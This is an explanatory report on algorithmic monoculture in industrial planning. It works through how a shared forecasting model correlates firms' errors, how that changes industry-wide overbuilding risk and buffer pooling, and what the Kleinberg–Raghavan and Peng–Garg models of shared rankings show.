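# Algorithmic monoculture in industrial planning: correlated errors when one model directs a whole industry

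## What does it mean for one model to plan a whole industry?

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) discusses it mainly for employers who screen job applicants and lenders who screen borrowers. In industrial planning, it arises when many firms get their demand forecasts, and the expansion plans based on them, from one source. These firms all make the model's mistakes at once, whereas some of the mistakes in separate forecasts would offset one another. Whether sharing a model leaves the firms worse off depends on how similar their errors would otherwise have been and how much accuracy the model adds.

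A shared planner is one model whose forecasts or decisions set the plans of many firms or production stages. A stage is one step in a production chain whose output the next step needs. In an invented example, five firms each run one stage and subscribe to the same planning model. One refines copper and silicon, one makes transformers and cooling units, one makes processors, one generates power, and one builds data centres. The model forecasts that customers will want 100 new data centres within four years. The firms begin a buildout, a rapid and large expansion of productive capacity across connected stages, and each sizes its part for 100. Their plans all agree with each other, but customers turn out to want only 70 data centres, so 30% of the new capacity stands idle at every stage.

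Such a planner makes five decisions for each firm, and each feeds into the next. For the chip plant, it first forecasts demand, such as the number of chips customers will want in each quarter for some years ahead. It compares this forecast with what the plant can already make to decide how much capacity to add. That capacity determines the plant's orders for machine tools, wafers and electricity. The planner then sets the buffers, which are the spare stock, capacity or time that the plant holds in case of error, and finally schedules what to install and produce, and when.

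The effect of a forecast error on later planning decisions is not proportional to its size. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, a statement based on work by 42 researchers, practitioners and technology leaders, gives the example of a product that ships in cases of 24, where it hardly matters whether demand is 63.5 units or 65.3. But many planning decisions are all-or-nothing, such as whether to add a second production line to a chip plant, and a small forecast error can reverse them.

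Firms also have to act on the forecast before they can check it. According to the same statement, recent lead times are about six months for semiconductor production and over twelve months for some specialised tool suppliers, while data centres wait two to four years for access to the grid. In the invented case, the power supplier therefore has to commit money based on the later years of the forecast long before the data-centre builder has sold enough space to test the early years.

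### Kinds of error

Noise is error that varies at random around the truth. If the component maker's forecast of transformer orders is 4 per cent high in March, 3 per cent low in April and 1 per cent low in May, with no pattern, most of the error cancels out over a year. Bias is error in the same direction each time, so it does not cancel out. *Supply Chain Planning 2026*, a Boston Consulting Group report (Garro, Caffrey and colleagues, 2026), describes a case at a medical technology company. The company's planning system had wrong figures for lead times and capacity limits and an incomplete picture of stock, so it called for too much production even when the demand figures it received were accurate. After the company corrected those figures and tightened its planning process, the demand signal fell by about $100 million.

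Error correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two planners' errors move together, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical up to scale). If the chip plant and the power supplier forecast separately but overshoot and undershoot in the same years, ρ is close to 1, even if the chip plant's misses are always twice as large. The higher ρ is, the less the errors cancel when one adds up the whole industry's plans. A low ρ does not rule out a shared mistake, because correlation ignores constant bias. Two planners can both forecast a fifth too high on average while the rest of their errors are unrelated.

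The opposite of monoculture is polyculture, in which decision-makers rely on different algorithms or judgements. The five firms would form a polyculture if the materials producer trusted its engineers, the chip plant used its own statistical model, and the others each used a different method. Garro and colleagues report on a small polyculture inside a single company, a maker of medical products whose regional teams forecast with different tools and methods. Accuracy was above 80 per cent for some products and between 30 and 40 per cent for others. The company then replaced this polyculture with centralised forecasting, using AI software that picked the best-fitting model for each product and region, and average accuracy rose substantially, from roughly 65 per cent to above 75. However, the average doesn't show whether the remaining errors now fall in the same months everywhere, which would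 matter most to a supplier serving all the regions.

This report distinguishes two ways that errors reach many firms. A common-mode error is one fault that affects many units at once because they share its source. The forecast of 100 data centres was one such error, because it misled all five firms on the same day. In a cascade, each unit fails because the previous one did. Suppose the forecast was right, but contaminated gas stops the chip plant for four months. Without chips, the builder cannot open its halls and stops paying for power. The power supplier, short of revenue, cancels its transformer order, and the component maker lays off a shift.

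One way to tell a cascade from a common-mode error is to imagine cutting the links between the firms. The cascade would stop at the chip plant, but a firm that had built for 100 data centres would still have built too much. A separate, correct forecast would spare the power supplier the common-mode error, but the supplier would still lose its customer when the chip plant went down. The two can combine when a shared planner sets every firm's buffers too small, so that an ordinary breakdown at one stage spreads to the next.

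### Four degrees of sharing

"Using the same model" can mean several things. In the loosest sense, firms share only data or a published forecast. For example, each of the five firms reads the same agency's projection of data-centre demand, then plans with its own staff and software. An outsider looking at their purchasing records would find no common system, but if the projection is 40 per cent too high and all five start from it, they all overbuild.

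Firms that buy the same vendor's software also share its forecasting method, default settings and rules for filling gaps in the data. Each firm still runs the software on its own figures, so some errors stay within one firm, as they did at the medical technology company with the wrong lead times. But according to *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, a relatively small set of specialists designs and maintains the systems that standardise many recurring decisions across a supply chain, and this central design makes it hard to reflect local circumstances.

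Firms may also buy separate tools from rival vendors who have all built on one AI model, and may wrongly believe that this gives them a polyculture. *Scaling Sameness* (2026), an explainer from the Australian AI research body Gradient Institute, says that agents built on the same underlying model tend to share blind spots and ways of reasoning. To a degree, so do agents built on different models whose makers used similar data and techniques. The explainer concerns AI agents that check each other's work, but its main warning also applies to planning. When such agents all fail in the same way, their agreement looks like corroboration. If the chip plant's tool and the power supplier's tool produce the same figure for 2029, both firms will probably be reassured, but the agreement is weak evidence for the figure if the tools have a common origin.

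In the most centralized arrangement, one planner issues a single plan that all the firms must carry out. One forecast replaces the five, so the firms necessarily share the same errors. The advantage over looser arrangements is that a planner that sees every order can stop two chip plants from both building for the same customers.

Error correlation can be high at every one of these degrees. Five firms that each build their own model may make nearly the same errors if they all use the same wrong projection as an input, while five users of one vendor's package may make quite different errors if their own data dominate the result. The number of vendors is therefore a poor guide to ρ. Moving from a published forecast to a planner with authority does change who can depart from the common figure. A manager who distrusts an agency's projection can plan for less, but under a central planner that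 manager has to persuade the planner or whoever oversees it.

### From maize to software to algorithms

The word monoculture comes from farming, where the standard cautionary tale is the southern corn leaf blight of 1970. American seed companies had come to rely on maize with Texas male sterile cytoplasm, which produces no working pollen, so seed growers didn't have to remove the pollen-bearing tassels. Breeders had added this cytoplasm to their lines through the 1960s, and by 1970 almost all hybrid maize in the United States carried it, according to *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens*. Then a new race of a fungus appeared that was exceptionally virulent on that maize. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) puts the loss at about 16 per cent of the national crop,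 or about $8 billion in today's money. The epidemic also alarmed scientists about other crops, and the National Academies say it led to the 1972 report *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops*.

The 2024 article describes the epidemic as an unlucky consequence of a real advance in seed production. This disputes the usual view that breeders made a grievous error by ignoring the dangers of uniformity. According to the article, public research ended the epidemic within a year. The question of blame matters less for the comparison with planning, because the seed companies each made a sensible choice and their choices still left nearly the whole crop open to one fungus. The quick recovery is harder to apply to industry, because farmers replant every spring, while a power station or chip plant stands for decades and can't be replaced with a different design the following year.

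Computer security experts took up the analogy next. *CyberInsecurity* (2003) argued that most of the world's computers were vulnerable to the same viruses and worms at the same time because they ran Microsoft's operating system, and that the only way to stop this was to avoid a monoculture in operating systems. After the financial crisis, the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, whom Kleinberg and Raghavan quote, compared converging methods of credit assessment to a crop exposed to one unforeseen bug. Kleinberg and Raghavan then used a simple mathematical model of two competing firms to show that sharing an algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even without a shock.

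These older analogies are limited because a fungus spreads from field to field and a worm from machine to machine, so each combines a shared weakness with something like a cascade. A wrong forecast does not have to spread. It is in all five plans from the moment the firms receive them, so quarantining one firm would not protect the others.

### An AI-directed buildout, and planning as it is now

A shared planner would matter most in a scenario where AI can do most mental work. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) sketches three phases of physical expansion that might follow. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, who wear sensors, perhaps just phones with cameras and microphones, and receive advice in real time. AI uses the data to improve processes across whole factories and industries. It also coordinates many people on complicated projects by tracking what they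 do and adjusting plans. The second phase brings fully autonomous robot factories, with groups of machines that can jointly make more such machines. The third is manufacturing at very small scales.

Davidson and Hadshar guess that physical output would rise about tenfold in the first phase. They multiply roughly 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run organisations and 2 for people who move from mental to manual work, then round the result from 12 to 10. They call the piece a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its conclusions. The factor of 3 is the largest and the one that concerns planning. It rests on the observation that top firms are about three times as productive as the average, and it is generous to assume that better direction could close that gap. Garro and colleagues found that companies with access to much the same planning software got very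 different results, depending on how well they had built it into their decisions. An AI that directed the work itself might avoid some of that difficulty, but nobody has tried this at the scale of an industry.

Binder (2026) presents a later version of this argument in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, concluding from standard data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. If capacity doubled along with output, the net capacity added in a year would equal all the capacity that existed at its start, so one year's forecast would govern far more capacity than it does in an economy growing by a few per cent. Davidson and Hadshar refer to AI systems in the plural, and their argument does not require them all to be one model. A single shared planner is a further assumption, which makes it a limiting case of their scenario.

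No single planner runs an industry today, but large companies use planning software widely. Garro and colleagues' report draws on a survey of more than 180 planning leaders in late 2025, in which over 70 per cent of companies had invested in an advanced planning system, software that plans demand, supply, inventory and production together. Demand forecasting is the most common use of AI at scale. Only about one leader in five said that AI had delivered meaningful value so far, and 7 per cent said so of generative AI or of agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. The consultants, who sell help with organisational change, conclude that technology delivers value only alongside such change, but other surveys also show caution. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, asked 140 senior supply-chain leaders in November 2025 and found that 17 per cent were seeking to redesign their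 processes around AI immediately, while the other 83 per cent were adding it step by step. It also found no vendor offering a single platform for running a whole supply chain. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *AI Moves from Experimentation to Operational Decision Making* reports figures from the software vendor RELEX showing that 54 per cent of respondents prefer that AI recommend and people decide, and 10 per cent would trust AI to decide alone.

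Microsoft has used language models for demand forecasting and order fulfilment in its cloud supply chain, and the Chinese retailer JD.com uses AI to explain its statistical forecasts to the managers who must act on them. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, which describes both, calls physical supply chains "far from fully autonomous" because much of what happens in them is not reliably recorded.

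In an August survey by Gartner (2026), AI accounted for 67 per cent of digital investment in supply chains, but 55 per cent of supply-chain chiefs were unclear about the return. Vendors of planning software are adding conversational assistants to their products and are also testing agents in them. When several vendors build on the same AI company's model, a manufacturer can share a base model with its suppliers and competitors without any of them having decided to.

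## How does sharing a model change the industry's total error?

Suppose twenty firms of equal size make power transformers, and each must decide today how much capacity to have in four years. Each firm forecasts total demand for transformers and builds enough to meet a twentieth of it, so a firm whose forecast is 10% too high ends up 10% too large. If customers can buy from any of them, one firm's surplus can fill another's shortfall. The error in total capacity is then what matters for the industry, and it equals the average of the twenty firms' percentage errors. This depends on the firms making the same product. Errors at different stages of a supply chain would not offset in this way, since spare transformers can't replace missing chips.

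Suppose each firm's forecast error has a standard deviation (σ) of 10%, and assume for now that the forecasts have no bias. If the errors follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve, about two in three forecasts fall within 10% of the truth.

### Adding up the errors

The variance of an error is the square of its standard deviation, and it is easier to work with because variances add up in a simple way. The variance of a sum of n errors has one term for each firm and one for each ordered pair of firms. Each firm contributes σ². Each pair contributes the covariance of its two errors, which is ρσ² when both have standard deviation σ and their correlation is ρ. There are n firms and n(n−1) ordered pairs, so the variance of the sum is nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ². The average is the sum divided by n, and dividing an error by n divides its variance by n². This leaves:

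variance of the average error = σ²(1 + (n−1)ρ) / n

standard deviation of the average error = σ√((1 + (n−1)ρ) / n)

If the twenty forecasts are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation shrinks to σ/√n. The square root of 20 is about 4.47, so the industry's error is about 2.2%.

Now suppose all twenty firms switch to one model with a 5% error. Every firm makes the same mistake, so ρ is 1, the number of firms drops out of the formula, and the industry's error is also 5%. That is more than double the industry's previous error, even though each firm's own error has halved.

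The gap is much wider for large mistakes. With independent forecasts, the industry overbuilds by more than 10% only if the average error exceeds 4.47 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 4 in a million if errors are normally distributed. With the shared model, the threshold is only two standard deviations, and the probability is about 2.3%. Adopting the shared model therefore makes overbuilding on this scale nearly 6,000 times as likely, even though its forecast is twice as accurate as the independent ones.

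### How many planners is a group worth?

Another way to express the loss is to ask how many independent planners would have the same average error as a given group of correlated ones. The average error of m independent planners has variance σ²/m. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for m gives:

effective number of planners = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the same problem for someone who consults several sources with related errors. They found that the most one can learn from such sources tends to be "remarkably low". Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give Clemen and Winkler's result for equally correlated experts, which is the formula above.

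Dividing the top and bottom by n turns the formula into 1/(ρ + (1−ρ)/n). As n grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks toward zero and the effective number approaches 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.3, twenty planners are equivalent to about 3.0 independent ones, a hundred are equivalent to about 3.3, and adding more can never raise the effective number above 3.33. However, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a paper about panels of AI judges, notes that this ceiling does not always hold when some pairs are more correlated than others. A twenty-first firm with a truly different method could still raise the effective number considerably.

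The shared model with a 5% error gives the industry the same total error as four independent planners with a 10% error each, because (10/5)² = 4. It therefore gives a smaller total error than the separate planners whenever their effective number is below four.

### Separate planners are not independent either

The case against the shared model has so far assumed that the separate planners' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), which is the most favourable assumption for them short of negative correlation. At ρ = 0.3, the formula puts the industry's error with separate planners at about 5.8%, compared with 5% under the shared model. The two arrangements break even when the variance of the separate planners' average equals that of the shared model, so 100(1 + 19ρ)/20 = 25 and ρ = 4/19, or about 0.21.

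| Planning arrangement | Industry's error | Effective number of 10%-error planners | Chance of overbuilding by more than 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, ρ = 0 | 2.2% | 20 | 4 in a million |
| Separate, ρ = 0.1 | 3.8% | 6.9 | 0.4% |
| Separate, ρ = 0.21 | 5.0% | 4.0 | 2.3% |
| Separate, ρ = 0.3 | 5.8% | 3.0 | 4.2% |
| Separate, ρ = 0.6 | 7.9% | 1.6 | 10% |
| Separate, ρ = 0.8 | 9.0% | 1.2 | 13% |
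| Shared model with a 5% error | 5.0% | 4 | 2.3% |

The break-even correlation depends on the number of firms and the accuracy of the shared model. With four firms it falls to zero, since even four independent forecasts leave an error of 5%. With twenty firms and a shared model that has an 8% error, it rises to about 0.62. For any given model and number of firms, whether sharing the model raises or lowers the industry's total error depends on how correlated the separate planners' errors already are.

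Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, estimated how correlated economists' forecast errors are, using the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly panel, from 1968 to 2023. For forecasts one to four quarters ahead, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. They regard zero correlation as unrealistic because forecasters rely on overlapping information. The gains from adding forecasters also shrank quickly. For growth one quarter ahead, averaging five forecasts cut the mean squared error by about 16%, and averaging fifteen cut it by only 18.5%.

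Even the lowest of these correlations is well over twice the break-even. If the transformer makers' errors were as alike as those of economists forecasting growth, separate planning would leave the industry with an error of about 9%, and a shared model would need to be only about a tenth more accurate than each firm's own forecast to do as well. These numbers may not carry over to manufacturers, because the economists all forecast the same national figures, no more than a year ahead, largely from public statistics. Manufacturers also know their own order books, which may make their errors less alike, though a surprise recession would throw off all their forecasts.

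The correlations Broomell and Budescu collected from other fields are also high, such as 0.60 among thirteen *Time* magazine staff who forecast annual page sales from the same five pieces of information. But these are correlations between judgements, not errors, and two excellent forecasters will give similar answers because both are close to the truth.

Giving each firm a different AI model would not guarantee a low ρ. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.77 between AI forecasting models, and *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.40 between small language models from different families.

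### Which errors does the shared model remove?

One can split each firm's error into a common part, identical for all twenty firms, and a private part that is unrelated from firm to firm. Diebold and colleagues show that this structure produces equal correlations, with ρ as the share of each firm's error variance that is common. At ρ = 0.3, the common part has a standard deviation of about 5.5% and the private part about 8.4%. Averaging over twenty firms cuts the private part to about 1.9% but leaves the common part unchanged. Together they combine to give the 5.8%.

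A shared model can therefore nearly halve every firm's error but hardly reduce the industry's. Suppose a model removes all the private error, such as stale data at one firm and an overconfident sales director at another, but keeps the common error. Each firm's error falls from 10% to 5.5%, which would look impressive in any one firm's trial of the software, but the industry's error falls only from 5.8% to 5.5%.

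To get down to 5%, the model also has to reduce the common part of the error, which may not be possible. If the firms all used the same outdated projection, a better model could correct it. But if the common part comes from a recession that nobody could have foreseen four years ahead, no model can remove it, and no shared planner could reach 5%. So a high ρ makes it easier for a shared model of a given accuracy to lower the industry's total error, but it can also be a sign that such accuracy is impossible.

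A low ρ is not necessarily good either, because the firms may be forecasting badly in different ways. In Broomell and Budescu's mathematical model of how experts combine clues, the correlation between two experts falls as each one's judgement becomes less reliable. Conversely, if each transformer maker halved its private error, ρ would rise from 0.3 to about 0.63, but the industry's error would fall slightly, to about 5.6%. A regulator who tracked only ρ would wrongly conclude that the industry's forecasts had got worse.

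### A common bias does not average out

The formula covers only noise. If every firm's forecast is also 4% too high on average, total capacity will be 4% too high on average, however many firms there are. The mean squared error of the total is the square of the bias plus the variance. For twenty firms with independent noise, it is 16 + 5 = 21, so the industry's typical error is about 4.6%, compared with 2.2% without the bias. The chance of overbuilding by more than 10% rises from 4 in a million to about 1 in 270, even though ρ is still 0.

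If twenty independent planners share a bias of about 4.5%, an unbiased shared model with a 5% error does as well as they do by mean squared error. Biases that differ between firms partly cancel. If ten firms lean 4% high and the other ten lean 4% low, the total has no bias. Separate planning therefore gives some protection against the bias of a particular method, which a shared model would pass on to every firm in full.

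### Joint buffers save less when errors are alike

Firms can often save money by holding their buffers jointly. Eppen (1979), in *Effects of Centralization on Expected Costs in a Multi-Location Newsboy Problem*, calculated the saving for a seller with several locations and normally distributed demand at each. The seller pays for every unsold unit and every unit of unmet demand. Eppen showed that separate stocks cost more than a central one, and that the saving depends on how correlated demand is across locations.

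Corbett and Rajaram (2011), in *Aggregation of Uncertainty and Multivariate Dependence*, compare separate stocks with a central stock for N equal locations. Separate stocks cost KNσ, where K depends on the costs of a spare unit and a missed sale. A central stock costs Kσ√(N + N(N−1)ρ). The ratio of central to separate cost is √((1 + (N−1)ρ)/N), the same factor as for the average forecast error. With twenty locations, pooling saves about 78% of the cost if demands are independent, about 42% at ρ = 0.3, and nothing at ρ = 1.

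Eppen's correlation is between demands in different places, but the same arithmetic applies to spare capacity held against forecast errors, provided that firms size it in proportion to the standard deviation of those errors. If each transformer maker wants to cover two standard deviations, a firm planning alone with a 10% error needs a 20% buffer. If the firms' errors are independent and they share one buffer, they need only about 4.5% of the industry's capacity. With the shared model, they need 10% whether they hold buffers separately or jointly, because all the firms would need the joint buffer at once. The shared model therefore halves the buffers of firms that hold their own, but firms that pool their buffers need more than twice as much as they would with independent forecasts.

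The whole comparison assumes that supply can move freely to wherever it is short. Bimpikis and Markakis note in *Inventory Pooling under Heavy-Tailed Demand* that Eppen's result likewise depends on a central stock serving every location at no extra cost. If long contracts tie buyers to one supplier, or if each transformer has to fit one customer's specification, one firm's surplus cannot serve another firm's customers. Then only each firm's own error matters, and the shared model leaves smaller shortages and surpluses on average at any value of ρ.

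### If the errors are not normal or the firms not equal

The formula for the standard deviation requires only that the errors have a finite variance. The probabilities also assume that the errors are normally distributed, and "4 in a million" is the least reliable number in the example. If the shape of the distribution is unknown, the chance of exceeding the mean by more than k standard deviations is at most 1/(1 + k²), by Cantelli's inequality. That allows up to 4.8% for the independent forecasts and up to 20% for the shared model. Real errors would probably give chances well below both limits, but the chance for the independent forecasts could still be far above 4 in a million.

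The formula fails for quantities with extremes so frequent that their variance is not finite. Bimpikis and Markakis found that a heavy-tailed distribution of this kind fitted a year's sales of 626 similar shoes at a North American retailer, while the normal curve fitted them poorly. For a class of heavy-tailed demands, they prove that pooling n independent locations cuts costs by a factor of n^((α−1)/α) instead of √n, where α is between 1 and 2 and a lower α means more frequent extremes. At the shoes' α of about 1.38, pooling twenty locations would cut costs by a factor of about 2.3, compared with 4.5 under normal demand. Demand for transformers may behave differently, but if errors in industrial forecasts have similar tails, separate planners lose part of their advantage because averaging reduces their total error less. Corbett and Rajaram show for broad classes of distributions that pooling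 is still worth less when demands are more strongly correlated.

A single value of ρ can also understate the risk of a large error if the correlation is higher in some years than in others. Suppose the twenty firms' errors are independent in 95% of years but have a correlation of 0.8 in the other 5%, when a shock hits the whole market. The overall correlation is 0.04, and using that in the formula with a normal curve gives about a 1 in 2,700 chance that the industry overbuilds by more than 10%. The actual chance is about 1 in 150, and nearly all of it comes from the years with a shock. Diebold and colleagues suggest that the correlation between economists' errors might rise in downturns, but leave this for future research.

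Diebold and colleagues prove that, for any pattern of variances and correlations, the formula still gives the average squared error of groups of forecasters if σ² is the average variance and ρ is the average covariance divided by that variance. So when all the firms are the same size, it is enough to know the average variance and average covariance, even if pairs of firms differ.

Differences in size matter more. When firms are unequal, the calculation has to weight each variance and covariance by the firms' shares of capacity, using the general expression that *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) applies to repeated tests of machine-learning models. If one transformer maker has half the industry's capacity and the other nineteen split the rest equally, independent forecasts with a 10% error leave the industry with an error of about 5.1%. The large firm's mistakes are too big for the others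 to offset, so the shared model with a 5% error gives a slightly smaller industry error even at ρ = 0.

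## Why would firms adopt the same model, and can that leave them all worse off?

In the transformer example, a firm that replaces its own forecast with the shared model's cuts its error from 10% to 5%, whatever its competitors do. If the firms' errors then stop offsetting one another, all the firms and their customers suffer, and one firm could barely reduce the harm by keeping its own forecast. Each firm therefore has enough reason to adopt the model for its accuracy, even where the industry would do better if some firms did not.

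A private model is also expensive. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point to the cost of collecting data, cleaning it and building models, which a vendor can spread over many customers. Firms also benefit from using compatible systems. A component maker whose largest customer sends forecasts through one planning system saves work by using the same system, and saves more as other customers join. Regulators can narrow the choice further by accepting only a few approved models, as with some insurance models.

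A manager may also not want to be the only one whose forecast was wrong. Herding means that decision-makers act alike, either by copying one another or by reacting the same way to the same signals. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers may copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own. This is inefficient for society but can be rational for managers who worry about their reputations. The lecture slides *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) explain the key assumption that able managers all see part of the same truth, while less able ones see unrelated noise. Agreeing with others is then a sign of ability. A manager whose new plant loses money looks better if every competitor built one too, because the same unpredictable event can mislead even able people.

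Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed in a comment on the paper that, except in degenerate cases, managers in this model would herd even if able managers' signals were not correlated. Correlation may still affect how often they herd. In the later model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, experts are more likely to herd when their information is highly correlated, and less likely when they already have a high reputation. None of this work concerns planning software, but a planning director who buys the market leader's product probably gets similar protection from blame. Herding may therefore help sell the product, and if the product gives every competitor the same information, it may also make further herding more likely.

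How far firms have already converged is unclear. Gartner found that no vendor offers a single platform for a whole supply chain, which suggests that planning software is still fairly fragmented. The AI models underneath may be much less fragmented. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, expect thousands of freight customers to choose carriers through "a handful of foundation models", but they give no market shares.

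### Two firms and one better ranking

Firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model care only about choosing well, not about cost, compatibility or reputation, but adopting the same algorithm can still leave them all worse off.

Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each applicant would be worth as much to one firm as to the other, but neither firm knows how much. Each firm chooses between its own private ranking of the applicants and an algorithm's ranking. The private rankings are equally accurate, and their errors are independent. The algorithm is more accurate, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking with the same mistakes. The firms then hire in random order. The first firm takes the top applicant on its ranking, and the second takes the highest-ranked applicant left on its own.

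In an invented example, two good applicants are each worth 100 to either firm and one bad applicant is worth nothing. A private ranking puts the bad applicant first 10% of the time, second 30% and last 60%. The algorithm does better, with 5%, 28% and 67%. Both methods put the two good applicants in random order.

If both firms use private rankings, the firm that goes first hires the bad applicant 10% of the time, so it expects 90. In the other 90% of cases, it hires a good applicant and leaves one good and one bad. The second firm then ranks the bad applicant above the remaining good one 25% of the time. That is the 10% of cases where it ranks the bad applicant first, plus half of the 30% where it ranks the bad applicant second, since its top choice is equally likely to be the one already hired. The second firm therefore hires the bad applicant in 22.5% of cases (0.9 × 0.25) and expects 77.5.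 Since each firm is equally likely to go first, each expects 83.75.

If both firms use the algorithm, the first expects 95. The second has to take the algorithm's number two, who is the bad applicant 28% of the time, so it expects 72. The average is 83.5, slightly less than before, although the algorithm is better than either private ranking. The same method gives the remaining cases:

| A firm's expected gain | Rival uses its private ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
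|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its private ranking | 83.75 | 83.13 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 88.95 | 83.50 |

The algorithm gives the firm more in each column, so adopting it is a dominant strategy. Both firms adopt it, and their combined gain falls from 167.5 to 167. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey longer.

The result depends on two conditions. One is a preference for the first position, which means that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top applicant on either ranking is worth more, on average, than the second applicant on that ranking. This makes an independent ranking valuable to the firm that hires second. The other is a preference for weaker competition, which means that a firm does better when the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking, because better applicants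 remain. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when both conditions hold, however accurate the private rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off.

When the algorithm is no better than a private ranking, a firm whose rival uses it prefers to keep its own ranking, because an independent opinion is valuable. At some higher level of accuracy, the firm earns the same whether it also adopts the algorithm or keeps its own ranking. But keeping its own ranking now earns it less than when neither firm used the algorithm, because a rival with the algorithm leaves worse applicants behind. So at this level of accuracy, both firms are worse off if both adopt than if neither does. If the algorithm improves slightly more, each firm strictly prefers to adopt it, but both still earn less than if neither had.

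The loss need not be large or common. In the example, if the algorithm's chance of putting the bad applicant first stays at 5%, adoption is both dominant and harmful only when its chance of putting that applicant last is between about 66% and 67.5%. Above that, two firms with the algorithm do better than two without it. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention a case with three applicants and normally distributed noise in which the loss is about 4%. In a case with three firms, each gets about 0.551 instead of 0.552. Kleinberg and Raghavan also describe cases in which the result disappears. With Gumbel noise, a common type, a fresh opinion is worth no more than the next name on the old list, so sharing does no harm. In an example with 15 applicants and Laplacian noise, which has fatter tails than the normal curve, the second firm does better using its rival's ranking than its own equally accurate one.

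In the example, the total is highest, at about 172.1, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its private ranking. With the 5% held fixed, the algorithm would have to put the bad applicant last about 74% of the time before the total was higher with both firms using it. So there is a wider range, from about 66% to 74%, in which both firms adopt the algorithm although their total would be higher if one of them kept its private ranking.

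### Sites, suppliers and technologies

The example applies most directly to the choice of sites. Suppose two transformer makers each want one of three plots for a new plant, and one plot has a hidden problem with its grid connection. Each plot can go to only one firm, so the firm that chooses second takes the plot it ranks highest among those left, and the arithmetic is the same. This assumes that a plot is worth the same to both firms, which would be wrong if one of them already had a steel supplier next door.

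Suppliers fit less well, because one supplier can serve several customers. Until it runs out of capacity, no customer has to move down the list.

Process technologies hardly fit Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, because two firms can license the same winding process without taking it away from each other. If the percentages in the example described three processes, each firm would use the top one on its list. Sharing a ranking would then raise the average, with the two firms expecting 190 in total instead of the 180 they would expect with private rankings, but it would also raise the chance that both choose the bad process from 1% to 5%. The harm here is a greater risk of joint failure, as with forecasts of total demand. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the average itself falls, and they add that such a loss could be hard to notice because no single event would draw attention to it.

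### With many firms, the shape of the errors matters

The loss can be much larger in a big market. Peng and Garg, in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, consider many firms of equal size with fewer total positions than applicants. Each firm sees an applicant's true value plus some noise. In a monoculture, all firms see the same noisy score, while in a polyculture each firm's noise is independent. Applicants have preferences between firms, and the market settles into a stable matching, in which no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to what they have.

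In such a matching, every firm has the same cutoff score, and an applicant gets a position if at least one firm scores them above it. In a polyculture, an applicant's outcome therefore depends on their best score across all firms. That score is usually an overestimate, but with many firms the overestimate is nearly the same for everyone. Suppose there are 25 firms and the error in each score is equally likely to be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. An applicant's largest error then averages about 0.46, with a standard deviation of only about 0.04, so the order of the best scores is close to the true order. In the monoculture, each applicant's single error has a standard deviation of about 0.29, and adding firms does not reduce it.

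Peng and Garg prove that as the number of firms grows, firms in a polyculture come to hire only the best applicants, while firms in a monoculture stay as inaccurate as their shared algorithm. This holds even if each private evaluation is much noisier than the algorithm. The proof requires noise whose largest value becomes predictable over many draws. Uniform and normal noise meet this condition, as does, roughly, any noise with lighter tails than an exponential distribution.

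The conclusion reverses if the noise is long-tailed. Peng and Garg (2024) prove in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* that a large polyculture then hires at random. An applicant's best score mostly reflects the largest overestimate any firm made, and these overestimates are so large and uneven that differences in true value no longer matter. Heavy tails only slowed the gain from averaging for total capacity, but in this market they remove the polyculture's advantage completely.

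Peng and Garg also tested the idea with machine-learning models trained on real records of 2018 incomes. Each model used two of ten personal characteristics to predict whether someone's income was above a threshold, and five simulated firms used the predictions to fill 1,000 positions each. The Texas market had 13,593 applicants, of whom 5,055 were above the threshold. They drew 50 sets of five models of similar accuracy. For each set, they compared a polyculture, in which each firm used a different model, with the five possible monocultures, in which all the firms used the same one. The polyculture was more accurate than all five monocultures in 47 of the 50 sets. With data from California, it beat all five in only 19 sets, but it beat the average monoculture in 44. Peng and Garg suggest that the California errors may not have had the light tails that their proof requires.

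For manufacturers, the value of many separate assessments depends on how large the worst errors are. If twenty firms assess a supplier separately and even the most optimistic usually overrates it only slightly, they will tend to find the good suppliers. But if each firm occasionally makes an enormous mistake, the weakest suppliers can survive by finding one customer that badly overrates them.

### How bad can it get?

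Hedden and Raghavan conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. Raghavan also co-wrote the two-firm model, so he is partly reassessing his own result. They first question the assumption, shared by that model and Peng and Garg's, that separate decision-makers err independently. Human recruiters share biases, such as overrating attractive candidates, and separate algorithms learn from overlapping data, so both can make the same errors. The economists' forecasts are grounds for the same objection to independent planning.

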